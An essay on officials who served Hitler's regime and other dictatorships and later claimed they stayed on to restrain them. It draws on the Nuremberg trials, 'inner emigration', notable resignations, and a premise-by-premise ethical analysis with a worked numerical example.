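# Officials who served authoritarian regimes and claimed to restrain them from within

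## The officials, their posts and the courts that judged them

When Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, he inherited a working German state, with its ministries, courts and about 1.5 million civil servants. Many had begun their careers under the emperor and then served the democratic Weimar Republic, and most of them stayed on under Hitler. When courts and panels asked them why after the defeat of 1945, many answered that they had remained in office to prevent something worse, since only someone on the inside could soften a measure or help at least some of its victims. They added that those who had withdrawn had shirked responsibility and thought only of their own souls.

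Hannah Arendt, the political theorist who had reported on Adolf Eichmann's trial in Jerusalem, recorded the defence in roughly these words in *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, a 1964 lecture that *The Montréal Review* reprinted in 2023. She noted that the people who used it were usually civil servants, not conspirators against Hitler, and that neither his government nor Konrad Adenauer's later West German government could have done without their expert knowledge. Officials of other authoritarian states have since said much the same. The defence rests on several premises, any of which can be false even if the others are true.

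### An inherited civil service

A German civil servant held office for life, with legal claims to rank, salary and pension. The state secretary was the highest official in each ministry, directly below the minister. Most civil servants of 1933 were conservative, nationalist and authoritarian in outlook, according to *The Role of Civil Servants*, an article by the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum (USHMM). They regarded Hitler's government as legitimate and felt bound to obey its laws. Few were radical antisemites, though many thought Jews were "different" or had too much influence.

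The new government quickly changed the constitution these officials served under. An emergency decree followed the burning of the parliament building at the end of February, and in late March the Enabling Act let the cabinet make law without parliament or president. Within two weeks, further laws had dissolved the parliaments of the federal states, re-formed them to match the latest national vote, and put governors answerable to Berlin in charge. By January 1934 the states had lost all their sovereignty. The Nazis used the term *Gleichschaltung*, usually translated as "coordination", for this process of bringing every institution into line with the party's aims, purging or dissolving institutions where necessary.

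People and institutions often adapted to the Nazi regime of their own accord, which historians call "self-coordination". *'Self-Coordination' and Its Origins* (O'Byrne, 2022) uses the cabinet minutes of 1933 to trace how several senior officials did this. One of them, Johannes Krohn of the labour ministry, flatly rejected an order from Hitler in February to abolish a surcharge on medicines for insured patients. On 24 March he brought the cabinet a draft law to purge politically undesirable members from the works councils, the elected bodies that represented employees. Nazi gangs were already throwing council leaders out of the factories, and Krohn's ministry wanted to run the purge itself and keep it orderly.

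Most recent histories of the ministries conclude that men like Krohn did this because they shared enough of the Nazi outlook to want to. O'Byrne thinks this explains too little, because much the same corps of officials had done much the same thing in 1918 and 1919, when they drafted the constitution of a republic that most of them disliked. He argues that a ministry's staff will generally act to preserve the ministry and its powers, whatever they privately believe, though he does not deny that many of these officials sympathised with the regime. The dispute is hard to settle because few of them left diaries or letters from the time, and most of what they said about their motives dates from after the war. Even then, preventing worse was not the only reason they gave. Some cited loyalty to the state, and Krohn said that the change of government in January 1933 had been constitutional and had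 looked to him like the many others he had served through.

### The law of 7 April 1933

The Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service determined which officials kept their posts. Its title alluded to a common complaint among the Republic's enemies that party patronage had filled the service with unqualified people. USHMM's *Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service* gives the text. Article 3 retired officials "not of Aryan descent". Article 4 allowed the dismissal of anyone whose political past gave no assurance of unconditional support for the "national state", and Article 6 allowed forced retirement to simplify the administration. President Hindenburg insisted on sparing Jewish officials who had been in post since before the First World War, had fought at the front, or had lost a father or son in the war. The government revoked these exemptions after his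 death in 1934. The law also applied to judges, schoolteachers and professors, who counted as civil servants, as the *Third Ordinance to Implement the Law* (1933) specified a month after the law.

The law was the first major Nazi statute against Jews as Jews, and it was a catastrophe for the people it affected. But they were a small share of the whole service. Of 6,560 judges, prosecutors and ministry officials in the Prussian justice administration, the government removed 420: 128 as Jews, 100 as politically unreliable and 192 on grounds of economy. For the general administration, Hans Mommsen's *Nationalsozialismus und Beamtentum* (1966) reports figures from the interior ministry's head of personnel. In the senior grades, the clauses on race, politics and qualifications accounted for 211 of 1,663 posts in Prussia, or about one in eight, and for 106 of 2,339 in the other states. In the middle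 and lower grades, the share was under 2 per cent everywhere. These counts are provisional and omit people whom the party had driven out before April, but they leave no doubt that the great majority kept their jobs. The universities lost a much larger share. *The Expulsion of Academic Teaching Staff from German Universities, 1933–45* puts the loss at around a fifth of academic staff, who got little support from the colleagues who remained.

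Career officials had their own reasons to want such a law. Local party men had been sacking people at will since February, and the interior ministry feared that the administration would collapse. In her book on the civil service, the historian Jane Caplan finds that the ministry welcomed the law because it put the bureaucracy in charge of the purge.

Some officials pushed back against the law while carrying it out, with mixed results, as Mommsen's files from the labour ministry show. That ministry had many Social Democrats and some Communists in its subordinate offices. When the interior ministry wanted to dismiss Communists who had joined the service before November 1918, labour ministry staff objected that the clause covered only those who had entered later. The interior ministry then amended the law so that every Communist official had to go. A plea on behalf of several blind Jewish employees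 of an institution for the blind also failed. But from 1933 a pensions office in Chemnitz, backed by the ministry, held up the dismissal of a clerk of part-Jewish descent, and in August 1939 the party leadership let him stay.

According to the USHMM article, the civil servants who remained drafted, as part of their ordinary work, the decrees that defined who was a Jew, banned marriages between Jews and "German-blooded" people, blocked bank accounts, and let the state confiscate the property of people it had deported. They also wrote the compulsory sterilisation law. During the war, diplomats negotiated with foreign governments over the deportation of those countries' Jews.

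### The sequence of judgment

The first court to deal with these cases was the International Military Tribunal (1946) at Nuremberg, which had American, British, French and Soviet judges. It tried 22 leaders of Nazi Germany, sentenced 12 to death and 7 to prison, and acquitted 3.

Several of the accused before the International Military Tribunal were ministers or diplomats who had never commanded a killing. The defence argued that a common plan cannot exist in a complete dictatorship, because one man makes the plans. The judges called this argument unsound. "Hitler could not make aggressive war by himself", they wrote; he needed the cooperation of statesmen, military leaders, diplomats and businessmen. Those who cooperated knowing his aims became parties to the plan, and were not absolved because a dictator had assigned them their tasks. The judges also rejected the objection that international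 law binds only states, since men, not abstract entities, commit such crimes.

The ruling was narrower than it can sound when quoted. The judges required a concrete plan to wage war, and asked whether each defendant had known of it and taken part. They rejected the prosecution's argument that any significant part in the affairs of the Nazi Party or government was evidence of a criminal conspiracy, so holding office under Hitler was not a crime in itself.

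American military tribunals then sat in the same courthouse from 1946 to 1949. They held 12 trials with 177 defendants, according to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2011). The eleventh, the Ministries Case, was the important one for civil servants. USHMM's *Subsequent Nuremberg Proceedings, Case #11* lists 21 defendants, including three Reich ministers and a number of state secretaries, and dates the hearings from January to November 1948. In April 1949 the tribunal convicted 19 and acquitted 2. Most of the prison terms ran from 4 to 25 years, and in January 1951 the American High Commissioner cut eight of them. The four-power court had already tried Wilhelm Frick, one of the two ministers who signed the civil service law with Hitler. The other, Lutz Schwerin von Krosigk, was a defendant in the Ministries Case.

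The judges in the Ministries Case had a record of some 79,000 pages, including hundreds of captured documents that no earlier court had seen. At the start of their *Judgment* (1949), they committed to holding the defendants only to standards of duty that applied equally to officials of the Allied powers and every other nation, which makes the case relevant beyond Germany.

The Allies also extradited many suspects to the countries Germany had occupied, and all four occupying armies ran their own tribunals, according to the Museum of Tolerance's *The Judiciary and Nazi Crimes in Postwar Germany*. Instead of facing any of these courts, most officials went before German denazification panels, which classified people by their part in Nazism and could bar them from office.

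For half a century after the war, what the public knew about the conduct of Hitler's officials came largely from trials and from the officials themselves, because historians were slow to study the ministries. Nützenadel writes in the introduction to a history of the labour ministry that the studies of Nazi institutions begun in the 1960s mostly left the ministries out because few researchers thought the state bureaucracy had mattered much under Hitler. Large studies of the foreign office and of the justice, finance, economics, agriculture and transport ministries have appeared only in the past two decades or so.

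### Control Council Law No. 10

The American tribunals applied Law No. 10, which the Control Council (1945), the joint authority of the four occupying powers, had issued in December 1945. It covered crimes against peace, war crimes, crimes against humanity, and membership of an organisation that the International Military Tribunal had declared criminal. A person counted as having committed a crime if he was a principal or an accessory, ordered or abetted it, "took a consenting part therein", was connected with plans or enterprises involving it, or belonged to a group connected with it. For crimes against peace, the law also counted anyone who had held high political, civil, military or economic office.

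Under Law No. 10, official position neither freed a person from responsibility nor entitled him to a lighter sentence. A superior's order did not free him from responsibility either, though a court could consider it in mitigation. The Charter of the International Military Tribunal had a similar rule on orders, and the judges there had added the test of whether "moral choice was in fact possible". Neither text has a clause for an official who takes part in one wrong to prevent a greater one. A court that believed an official had done this could take it into account when judging his intent or when setting the sentence, which Law No. 10 left to what the tribunal considered just.

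The tribunals read the list narrowly, as Heller (2011) shows in detail in *The Nuremberg Military Tribunals and the origins of International Criminal Law*, although taken literally it could have convicted almost anybody of rank. They discarded the clause on high office because it implied guilt without fault. Under the other clauses, they required a crime specified in the indictment, the defendant's knowledge of it, and his participation in one of the listed ways. A job title could not prove knowledge. Doing nothing was criminal only where the defendant had a positive duty to prevent the crime or object to it. In practice, a defendant could be guilty by omission in two ways: as a commander responsible for his troops, or by taking a "consenting part" in the crime. The second was the one that threatened officials who might never have ordered anything but had seen the documents and had a duty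 to object.

The tribunals were sometimes careless about which of these forms they meant. The judges who convicted Karl Brandt for the medical experiments on prisoners combined four of the listed forms in a single sentence. Heller (2016), in *'Taking a Consenting Part'*, calls the consenting part a "lost mode of participation" that the American tribunals applied but no later court adopted.

Officials' work is mostly writing, so the rules on drafting mattered to them. In the High Command case, against senior officers, the tribunal held that a man was responsible for a superior's criminal order if he had used his own skill to turn a criminal idea into a workable order, but not if he had merely taken the order down. Heller points out that a defendant who sought a lighter sentence by showing that he had toned an order down had to admit that he had shaped it. General Walter Warlimont said he had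 softened the Commissar Order, under which German troops were to kill captured Soviet political officers. The tribunal did not believe this, and used his admission of initiative to convict him of the drafting. Rudolf Lehmann, a civilian and the high command's chief legal adviser, was convicted on similar reasoning for giving Hitler's ideas on military jurisdiction in the East their final, effective form.

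### Totalitarian rule and ordinary dictatorship

Some regimes whose officials claimed to restrain them were unlike Hitler's, and Arendt warned that most of her lecture applied only to totalitarian government. In an ordinary modern dictatorship, as she described it, the army or a single party seizes the state and ends political freedom. The regime may persecute its opponents ruthlessly, but private life and non-political work can go on more or less untouched. Its crimes are committed against declared enemies and remain recognisable as exceptions, and it does not openly acknowledge them. Her example of such a crime was the murder of the socialist deputy Giacomo Matteotti in Mussolini's Italy.

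Arendt held that totalitarian rule differs from ordinary dictatorship in its reach and its choice of victims. It kills people who are innocent even by the party's own standards. It also demands acceptance of its principles in every job of public significance, down to sports journalism, so anyone who takes part in public life is to some degree implicated. The law requires criminal acts, and a decent order looks irregular, as when Eichmann treated Himmler's instruction of autumn 1944 to stop the deportations as unlawful. A regime can also change from one type to the other, and Arendt thought the Soviet Union had probably done so around the fall of Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, soon after Stalin's death.

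By these criteria, an economist advising Franco or Pinochet served an ordinary dictatorship, and might work without the daily contact with crime that a post in Hitler's interior ministry involved. Historians have come to doubt the totalitarian half of the distinction more, at least as a description of how the Nazi state ran. Caplan wrote in *The Politics of Administration* (1977) that there was no longer any excuse for picturing that state as a "model totalitarian monolith". Ministries and party offices fought each other throughout, as the labour ministry's quarrels over the April law illustrate, and an official could sometimes use such a quarrel to protect someone. How much freedom he had depended on the ministry, the year and the matter in hand, and only the files can establish it.

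## Inner emigration, resignation and refusal

Officials who could not show that they had protected anyone could still say that they had never been Nazis at heart. This is usually called inner emigration, which means privately rejecting a regime while staying in the country and outwardly conforming. It is a weaker claim than having prevented something worse, because a person can despise a government for twelve years without ever obstructing it. The phrase came from novelists, who used it to explain why they had not gone into exile.

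### The writers' quarrel of 1945

From 1934, anyone who wanted to publish books in Germany had to register with a chamber of literature set up by the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, and prove "Aryan" descent. The novelist Frank Thiess went on publishing under this system, although the Nazis had burned two of his books in 1933. Histories of German literature usually credit him with the phrase "inner emigration", though Thomas Mann had also used it in 1933. Thiess remembered coining it in a letter protesting against the book burnings, but Bannasch points out in *‚Literatur der Inneren Emigration‘* that the surviving letter is dated 1 December 1934, about a year and a half after the burnings.

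Thiess wrote to Hans Hinkel, a manager of the Reich Chamber of Culture, that he had turned down a chance to leave because a German writer needed German soil and the German language. He said the authorities were now forcing him into an inner emigration, which he thought much harder and more painful than the outer kind. Two years later he had the greatest success of his career with *Tsushima*, a novel about a naval war.

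The public quarrel began in August 1945, three months after the German surrender. Walter von Molo, another novelist, published an open letter asking Mann, the most famous German writer in exile, to come home from the United States. He called Nazi Germany a "great concentration camp" and said that the German people, at their core, had nothing in common with the crimes. Molo had signed two pledges of loyalty to the Nazi leadership in 1933. But antisemites attacked him as a friend of the Jews, and in 1934 he left the learned societies and moved to a small town in Bavaria.

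Thiess joined the debate on 18 August with an article, "Die innere Emigration". He wrote that he had stayed in Germany because living through the period would leave him richer in knowledge and experience than watching the German tragedy from the boxes and stalls of a foreign theatre. *Die ‚Große Kontroverse‘ wiedergelesen* (Weinberg, 2020) also quotes his view that keeping one's character inside Germany had been harder than sending the Germans messages from abroad. Mann had sent such messages in his wartime broadcasts. Thiess ended by warning that exiles who came back too late might no longer understand their mother's language.

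Mann had not seen this article when he answered Molo. He finished his letter on 10 September, according to *I Do Not Lift a Stone* (2022). A New York exile paper printed a shortened version at the end of the month, and a Munich newspaper printed the full letter in October. Mann reminded those who had stayed that they had sworn loyalty to Hitler and "practised culture" under Goebbels. In his view, any book that could appear in Germany between 1933 and 1945 was less than worthless, smelled of "blood and shame" and should be pulped. He was warmer elsewhere in the letter and declared his solidarity with Germany, but he would not go back to live there. Many Germans were furious. One newspaper wrote that Germans could make peace with the whole world but not with Thomas Mann, who, it said, knew nothing of suffering.

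Mann's verdict on the books was too sweeping, since it condemned all of them regardless of their content. But he at least judged the writers by something they had done in public, whereas Thiess asked readers to judge them by what they had felt. Bannasch also objects that the phrase "inner emigration" makes staying and leaving look like two versions of the same choice. Jewish writers never had that choice, because the chamber would not register them however well they conformed.

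Some writers who had the choice gave up a good deal. Oskar Maria Graf wrote stories about ordinary country people, which Nazi cultural officials thought would suit their programme. After the book burnings of May 1933, he published an open letter titled "Burn me!", which made it impossible for him to live or write in Germany. He went to America and stayed there until he died in 1967.

### From writers to officials

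The phrase "inner emigration" soon spread from novelists who kept quiet at home, and could do fairly little harm, to people who had done a great deal of it. By the early 1960s, according to *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (Arendt, 1963), it covered men who had held posts under Hitler, some of them high ones, and who now said they had always been "inwardly opposed". Arendt thought the phrase had become something of a joke.

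Her worst example was Otto Bradfisch, who had belonged to one of the Einsatzgruppen, the mobile SS and police units that shot Jews and others behind the eastern front. He had presided over the killing of at least 15,000 people, but he told a German court that he had been inwardly opposed to it throughout. Arthur Greiser, the Nazi party chief of the Warthegau, a part of Poland that Germany had annexed, made much the same argument to a Polish court before he was hanged in 1946. He said that only his "official soul" had committed the crimes and that his "private soul" had always been against them.

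Both men may have been telling the truth. Arendt did not think it mattered, because no secret in Hitler's Germany was better kept than this sort of opposition. A fairly well-known inner emigrant, who in her view certainly believed himself to be sincere, once told her that people like him had to look even more like Nazis than ordinary Nazis did, to avoid giving themselves away. If so, outside evidence cannot show who was a secret opponent and who was an enthusiast, and their victims could not have told them apart either.

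Resignation, refusal and resistance differ from inner emigration in what the person does or stops doing. An inner emigrant in office carries on with the work, while an official who resigns stops, whether or not he gives a reason. One who refuses rejects a particular order and may well keep his job. A resister acts to obstruct or overthrow the regime and may need to stay in his job to do so. By this test Bradfisch was not an opponent of any kind, because he neither stopped the shootings nor left them to others.

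Arendt used a stricter test, taken from the legal scholar Otto Kirchheimer, which measured a person's guilt only by whether he had withdrawn from "significant participation in public life". She knew that some Germans had done so for all twelve years, but thought their number insignificant, even among members of the resistance. The test works well against men like Greiser, but it is too blunt for an official who used the powers of his post against a crime until they were taken away, as at least one German judge did.

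Silent opposition also did nothing for other people's consciences. Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportations, said that finding almost nobody against the killing had soothed his conscience most. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and the prosecution showed that he had worked far more zealously than his duty required. Still, his account of Heinrich Grüber, a Protestant clergyman, gives the claim some support. Grüber had come to him several times to ask for help for particular groups but, Eichmann said, had never objected to the work itself. Grüber told the court that words would have been useless. Arendt admired his courage, but thought that a clergyman might have had a duty to find out whether they were.

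### Whether an official could leave

Many defendants argued that they had no way out. In the Ministries Case, some told the judges that they had acted under duress and had been unable to resign.

The *Judgment* accepted part of this. It allowed that a man might not have been able to keep his office without complying, or that Hitler's government might have turned down offers of resignation. But there were other ways out, as the former finance minister Schwerin von Krosigk admitted, because no superior would have kept on a man who constantly showed that he disapproved of the criminal programmes. Each defendant had said as little as he could, and when one did dissent, he chose words "as soft and innocuous as he could find". The tribunal found that none had acted under coercion or duress.

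This is a strong inference about what would have happened, though it leaves open what a persistent objector might have suffered after losing his post. It creates a problem for anyone who says he restrained the regime by speaking up. If persistent objectors would have lost their posts, a man who held his for ten years cannot have objected very much. He might still have done some good quietly, by delaying papers or warning people, but he needs evidence of that.

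Another American tribunal, which tried commanders of the Einsatzgruppen, said that no law requires an innocent man to give up his life to avoid committing a crime he condemns. But a threat excused the crime only if it was "imminent, real, and inevitable", according to the text of the judgment in the Mazal Library. The judges also asked whether the man had agreed with the order. He could not plead duress if his will had merged with his superior's, according to the next lines in PHDN's *Nuremberg Trials*. Inner opposition therefore mattered in law, but only together with a real threat. Arendt thought a threat to one's life might legally excuse a crime but could never morally justify it. She also noticed that defendants pleaded fear surprisingly rarely.

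Research on soldiers and policemen gives little support to the common belief that refusal meant death. History News Network quotes Heinrich Gross, who ran an institute where staff killed children, as saying that the Nazis would have killed any employee who would not take part. The historian David Kitterman looked for people who had refused to execute Jews, hostages, partisans or prisoners of war, and by 1995 he had found 135 cases, some of individuals and some of groups. He told a conference that year that none of these people had died for refusing, according to Deseret News' *Not all died for trying to protect Jews*.

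A collection of this kind can include only refusals that left some trace, so it could miss a man whose officer shot him on the spot. But defence lawyers in the later West German trials had every reason to find such a man and never produced one. Refusal could still have serious consequences. Klaus Hornig, the officer about whom Kitterman was writing a book, ended up in Buchenwald concentration camp.

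Officers who received the same order sometimes responded differently. According to HistoryNet, Major Alfred Commichau, who commanded a German infantry battalion in Belarus in October 1941, ordered his three company commanders to kill the Jews in their areas. One obeyed promptly. Captain Nöll plainly had doubts and hesitated until he had the order in writing, but he then gave the job to his sergeant, and his company carried out the shootings. The third, Lieutenant Sibille, refused and suffered no serious consequences. A West German court convicted Nöll after the war. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's teaching module *Ordinary Soldiers* (2016) grew out of a workshop at West Point where the historian Waitman Wade Beorn presented his research on the prosecution.

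Some soldiers may have sincerely believed that they would die if they refused orders, and that belief, though mistaken, partly excuses them. It is harder to believe that a state secretary had the same fear, since he did not face a court martial for refusing to shoot and could see colleagues retiring. Even Franz Schlegelberger of the justice ministry, who told his judges that a worse man would have taken his place, eventually resigned, as Famous Trials notes.

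The regime killed people for organised resistance, including students in the White Rose group who distributed leaflets against it and officers who tried to assassinate Hitler in July 1944. Open solidarity with Jews was also very dangerous. Grüber was sent to Sachsenhausen and then Dachau after trying to reach a camp in France where German Jews were being held. Bernhard Lichtenberg, a Catholic priest in Berlin, prayed in public for all Jews and asked to go east with them. He died on the way to a concentration camp. Officials who said after the war that opposition meant death were often describing risks like these, although leaving a ministry did not carry the same risk.

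### Five departures

Some officials did leave, and their cases give some idea of the consequences. Friedrich von Prittwitz und Gaffron, the German ambassador in Washington, resigned in March 1933 because he would not represent Hitler's government. He lost his career but lived safely in Germany and went into Bavarian politics after the war. No other German ambassador followed him. The government replaced him with Hans Luther, a former chancellor, and its policy did not change.

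Carl Goerdeler, the mayor of Leipzig, had worked with the regime for longer and had served it as price commissioner. In November 1936, while he was abroad, his Nazi deputy removed the city's statue of the composer Felix Mendelssohn, who came from a Jewish family. Goerdeler tried to get it put back, failed, and left office in the spring of 1937. The statue did not return, but he was now free to travel, and he warned people in Britain, France and the United States about Hitler. He later joined the conspiracy against Hitler, and the regime executed him for that in 1945.

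In the summer of 1938 General Ludwig Beck, chief of the army general staff, argued that an attack on Czechoslovakia would bring on a European war that Germany would lose. He understood that one resignation would not be enough, so he urged the army's commander-in-chief, Walther von Brauchitsch, to lead the senior generals in resigning together. Brauchitsch refused. Beck resigned alone in August and agreed to Hitler's request to keep it secret, so the public did not learn of it until the end of October, when the crisis was over and Beck's deputy, Franz Halder, had already taken his place.

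Hitler's request for secrecy suggests he expected an open resignation to do some damage during a crisis. By agreeing, Beck gave up most of the influence his departure could have had. He later played a leading part in the plot to kill Hitler and died in July 1944 after it failed.

Lothar Kreyssig, a judge in the town of Brandenburg, tried to stop the killing of disabled people before he was removed from office. He was responsible for people with mental disabilities who were under legal guardianship, and in 1940 he realised that many of them were dying after being moved between institutions. He wrote to the justice minister, Franz Gürtner, and accused Philipp Bouhler, the head of Hitler's private chancellery, of murder. He also forbade the hospitals in his area to transfer any of his wards without his consent. Gürtner showed him the note in which Hitler had authorised the killings, and told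 him that a man who did not accept the Führer's will as a source of law could not remain a judge. Kreyssig did not accept it, so the ministry suspended him and later retired him on a pension. He spent the rest of the war on his farm.

The ministry forced him out but did not kill him, which supports what the Ministries judges said about persistent objectors. He is the only German judge known to have challenged the killing programme in this way. His challenge did not stop the programme, but he made a minister defend the killings to his face, which few people in Hitler's Germany managed. Officials could not claim afterwards that a judge had been unable to object.

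Germany occupied Norway in April 1940, and the judges of the Norwegian Supreme Court resigned together that December. Josef Terboven, Hitler's commissioner there, had denied that the court had any right to review his decrees, and the judges replied that they could not do their duty on those terms. The authorities replaced them with more compliant men, so the resignations did not restore any legal check on the occupation. But Norwegians knew that the judges had resigned and why. In early 1941 the bishops cited the resignations in a protest of their own, and the next year most of the clergy gave up their state offices and most teachers refused to join a Nazi teachers' association. It is hard to say how much of this would have happened without the resignations. Norwegian judges also had advantages that a German official lacked, including a government in exile and a public that mostly regarded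 the regime as foreign. The Danish government also resigned collectively, in 1943.

These five cases are too few to prove a rule, and people remember them partly because they were unusual. None of the men who left died for leaving, although two died for what they did later. A single official's resignation usually changed little. The German state could replace an ambassador, a mayor or a chief of staff within months and often keep the reason quiet, so officials who stayed because they thought leaving would make no difference were probably right about that.

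In her 1964 lecture, Arendt agreed that the people who withdrew had been powerless, and she thought this a valid excuse for taking no responsibility for what went on around them. She said they had refused because they did not want to live with themselves as murderers, and that they had not expected to change the world. She also argued that a government depends on the support of the people who serve it, and asked her audience to imagine what would happen if enough of them withdrew that support at once. Beck's plan and the Norwegian court's decision both relied on enough people withdrawing together. An official who justifies staying by saying that he is preventing worse must actually be preventing it, while someone who leaves to avoid becoming a murderer does not need to achieve anything by leaving.

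## The "preventing worse" argument, premise by premise

The strongest version of the argument for staying goes like this. A conscientious person holds a post in a government that does terrible things. The post lets him soften some of them, and he does. If he left, somebody harsher would take over and the people he now protects would suffer. His work also does some harm, but less than he prevents. If that ever stopped being true, he would notice and leave. Resigning now would therefore keep his conscience clean by letting other people suffer.

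Each premise needs its own evidence. The influence premise is that the post gives its holder power to reduce harm. The best support would be files showing that officials of the same rank had got measures changed or delayed. Even in a democracy, a post can carry less power than its holder thinks. *Complicity and Lesser Evils* (Luban 2021), an article about two lawyers who served in Hitler's government, mentions a tax lawyer whom the Reagan administration fired at once when she told it that it could not legally give tax exemptions to universities that discriminated by race.

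The use premise is that the official actually uses his power. Memos from the time and testimony from people he helped would support this, but a statement he wrote for his own trial is much weaker evidence. The replacement premise is that whoever took over the post would do more harm. Judging it requires knowing who was next in line, who would choose the successor, and what happened when other officials left. Luban points out that the superior who picks the successor may be the same man who has been tolerating the official's objections. In that case it is not obvious why he would pick a fanatic.

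The balance premise is that the harm prevented exceeds the harm the official's service adds. The evidence has to cover everything he did for the regime, not just a few good deeds in a ten-year career. It also has to cover normalisation, in which respected people in office make a regime's conduct look acceptable. And it has to show that the people he is said to have spared escaped harm, because an exemption on paper may not have kept anyone alive.

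Suppose an official is 80 per cent sure of the influence premise, and 80 per cent sure of each of the use, replacement and balance premises, assuming the ones before it are true. He should then be only about 41 per cent sure that all four are true. His safeguard against being wrong is the exit premise, that he will notice when the other premises fail and will then leave. Good evidence for it would be a limit that he set in advance and a resignation when the regime crossed it.

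### George the chemist

The best-known test of the replacement premise is a story by the philosopher Bernard Williams in *Utilitarianism For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George has just earned a doctorate in chemistry. He has poor health and small children, and cannot find work. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George declines because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the research will continue anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples who would probably pursue it more zealously. He is making the offer partly because this worries him.

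Utilitarians judge an act by its consequences for everyone's welfare, and Williams thought they would obviously have to tell George to accept the job. On their view, people are as responsible for harm they fail to prevent as for harm they cause, which Williams called "negative responsibility". He thought accepting was the wrong answer for George, because opposition to these weapons is one of the commitments George's life is built around. Williams found it absurd to expect a man to drop such a commitment whenever somebody else's plans changed which act would have the best consequences, and he called this an attack on the man's integrity. His objection did not rest on how miserable George would be in the job, since one man's misery weighs little against a weapons programme.

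But Williams did not think integrity always came first. In his other story, a traveller named Jim comes across soldiers who are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to let nineteen of them go if Jim shoots one, and the villagers beg him to agree. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot. An official who can stop a particular deportation is in a position rather like Jim's, but one who does the ministry's ordinary work a little less eagerly than a replacement would is much closer to George.

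Both stories supply facts that a real official would have to find out. The older chemist, for example, already knows who the other candidate is. Williams conceded that examples of this kind arbitrarily restrict the choices and leave out how the person got into the situation. Both omissions matter because an official may be able to transfer to a harmless department, and he may have helped create the situation he now says he is containing.

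*Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill 2013) is more favourable to people who take jobs like George's. MacAskill measures what a person achieves in a job by subtracting what the replacement would have achieved. If a charity doctor saves ten lives a week and her replacement would have saved nine, she makes a difference of one life a week. He applies the same subtraction to harmful work. An engineer who joins a petrochemical company and gives away much of her salary makes nobody worse off, as long as the company would emit at least as much carbon dioxide with somebody else in her job. MacAskill grants that George may have good reason to refuse, but replies that many people have no deep commitment against taking a controversial job, and that some who do are mistaken about what taking it would achieve.

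A capable official will find it hard to meet the condition that she does no more harm than her replacement. MacAskill assumes that a charity's second choice will usually be slightly worse at the work. If so, a ministry that loses its best lawyer will also get a slightly worse one, and its decrees may come out later or with more loopholes. MacAskill's example from Nazi Germany is Oskar Schindler, who made mess kits and ammunition for the army and used the money to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran his factories less efficiently than another manager would have, so his case doesn't support an official who was proud of doing his job well. MacAskill also excludes "reprehensible" careers, such as that of a concentration camp guard, from this defense.

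He also helped to found 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that played down its own earlier use of the argument in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). It told readers that they would need much more detailed analysis before concluding that a job made little difference because somebody else would do it. It suggested that applicants ask the employer what it would do if it could not hire them, and said that people who suit a job well are probably not especially replaceable.

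Defendants after the war often made the weaker claim that somebody else would have done it if they had not. Arendt accepted this as a description of bureaucracy, in which every official is a replaceable cog. But she thought it was no answer in court, where the judge would ask why this particular man had become a cog or remained one. The claim also doesn't show that he prevented anything, since he spared nobody by staying if his successor would have done the same. He has to show that the successor would have been worse, which becomes harder the more he insists that anyone in his position would have done what he did.

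### A worked example

The balance premise can fail even when an official does real good. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a regime plans to deport a large group of people and an interior ministry official could get 1,000 of them exempted. There is a 50 per cent chance that a successor would be harsher and not ask for the exemption; otherwise the successor would argue for it just as well. The official's objection has a 20 per cent chance of deciding the matter. By staying, he can therefore expect to spare 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 100 people. But a less competent man would leave gaps in the deportation lists, so the official's competence adds 500 victims. On balance, his staying results in 400 more victims.

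More generally, staying reduces the harm only if N × p × q is greater than H. Here N is the number of people the official could spare, p is the chance that a successor would be harsher, q is the chance that his objection decides the matter, and H is the number of additional victims his competence causes. The table shows what happens when some of these numbers change.

| Change to the example | People he expects to spare | Victims his competence adds | Net result |
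|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 500 | 400 more victims |
| The successor would certainly be harsher | 200 | 500 | 300 more victims |
| His objection would certainly decide the matter | 500 | 500 | No difference |
| 90% chance of a harsher successor, 80% chance that his objection decides | 720 | 500 | 220 fewer victims |
| He could spare 6,000 people | 600 | 500 | 100 fewer victims |
| The successor would be just as competent | 100 | 0 | 100 fewer victims |

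Neither probability can make the result favourable by itself, even at 100 per cent. Unless both are high, the number he could spare has to exceed 5,000, or the number he adds has to fall below 100. An official's best argument is probably that his successor would have been just as competent. If he is unsure of that, he should multiply the 500 by the chance that the successor would have been less competent, and his staying helps only if that chance is below 20 per cent. So he needs a successor who is likely to be harsher and very likely to be at least as able. There were such people in Hitler's Germany, but he cannot assume that one of them would have replaced him.

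Although the expected figure is 100, his presence spares nobody in nine cases out of ten, while the 500 extra victims suffer in every case. He will also remember the people he helped, some of whom may write to thank him, much more easily than the people who would have escaped if he had drawn up a worse list. And he may overrate his influence. Luban notes that an official who thinks he talked a leader out of something may not know about the leader's other reasons, or about other people lobbying for the same thing.

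Even if the total is favourable, the official might not be justified in staying. MacAskill's engineer makes nobody worse off, but here 500 people are worse off because the official stayed, and they may not be the people he was trying to help. MacAskill accepts that a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with the organs. He is more willing to permit harm when it is an unintended side effect and the benefit is much larger. That exception is hard to apply to someone who drafts a deportation order, because deportation is the order's purpose.

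### Why officials stay too long

These numbers would also change over time. Suppose an official expects to spare 300 people in his first year and to add 100 victims. Each year after that, the regime listens to him a little less and asks a little more of him, so he spares 50 fewer people and adds 50 more victims. If he leaves after two or three years, he has spared 300 more people than he has harmed. By the end of the fifth year the two totals are equal, and by the end of the sixth he has harmed 300 more than he has spared. He is right to stay at first, but whether he does good overall depends on when he leaves.

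The economist Albert Hirschman doubted that people in this position leave in time. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he wrote that members of a declining organisation can leave ("exit") or try to change it from within ("voice"). Loyalty makes leaving harder. City Ethics, a website on ethics in local government, notes that he thought this could be good for voice, because a loyal member has more reason to speak up than one who can easily leave. But Hirschman also saw that the worse things get, the more indispensable an official feels, and the surer he is that leaving would do more harm than staying.

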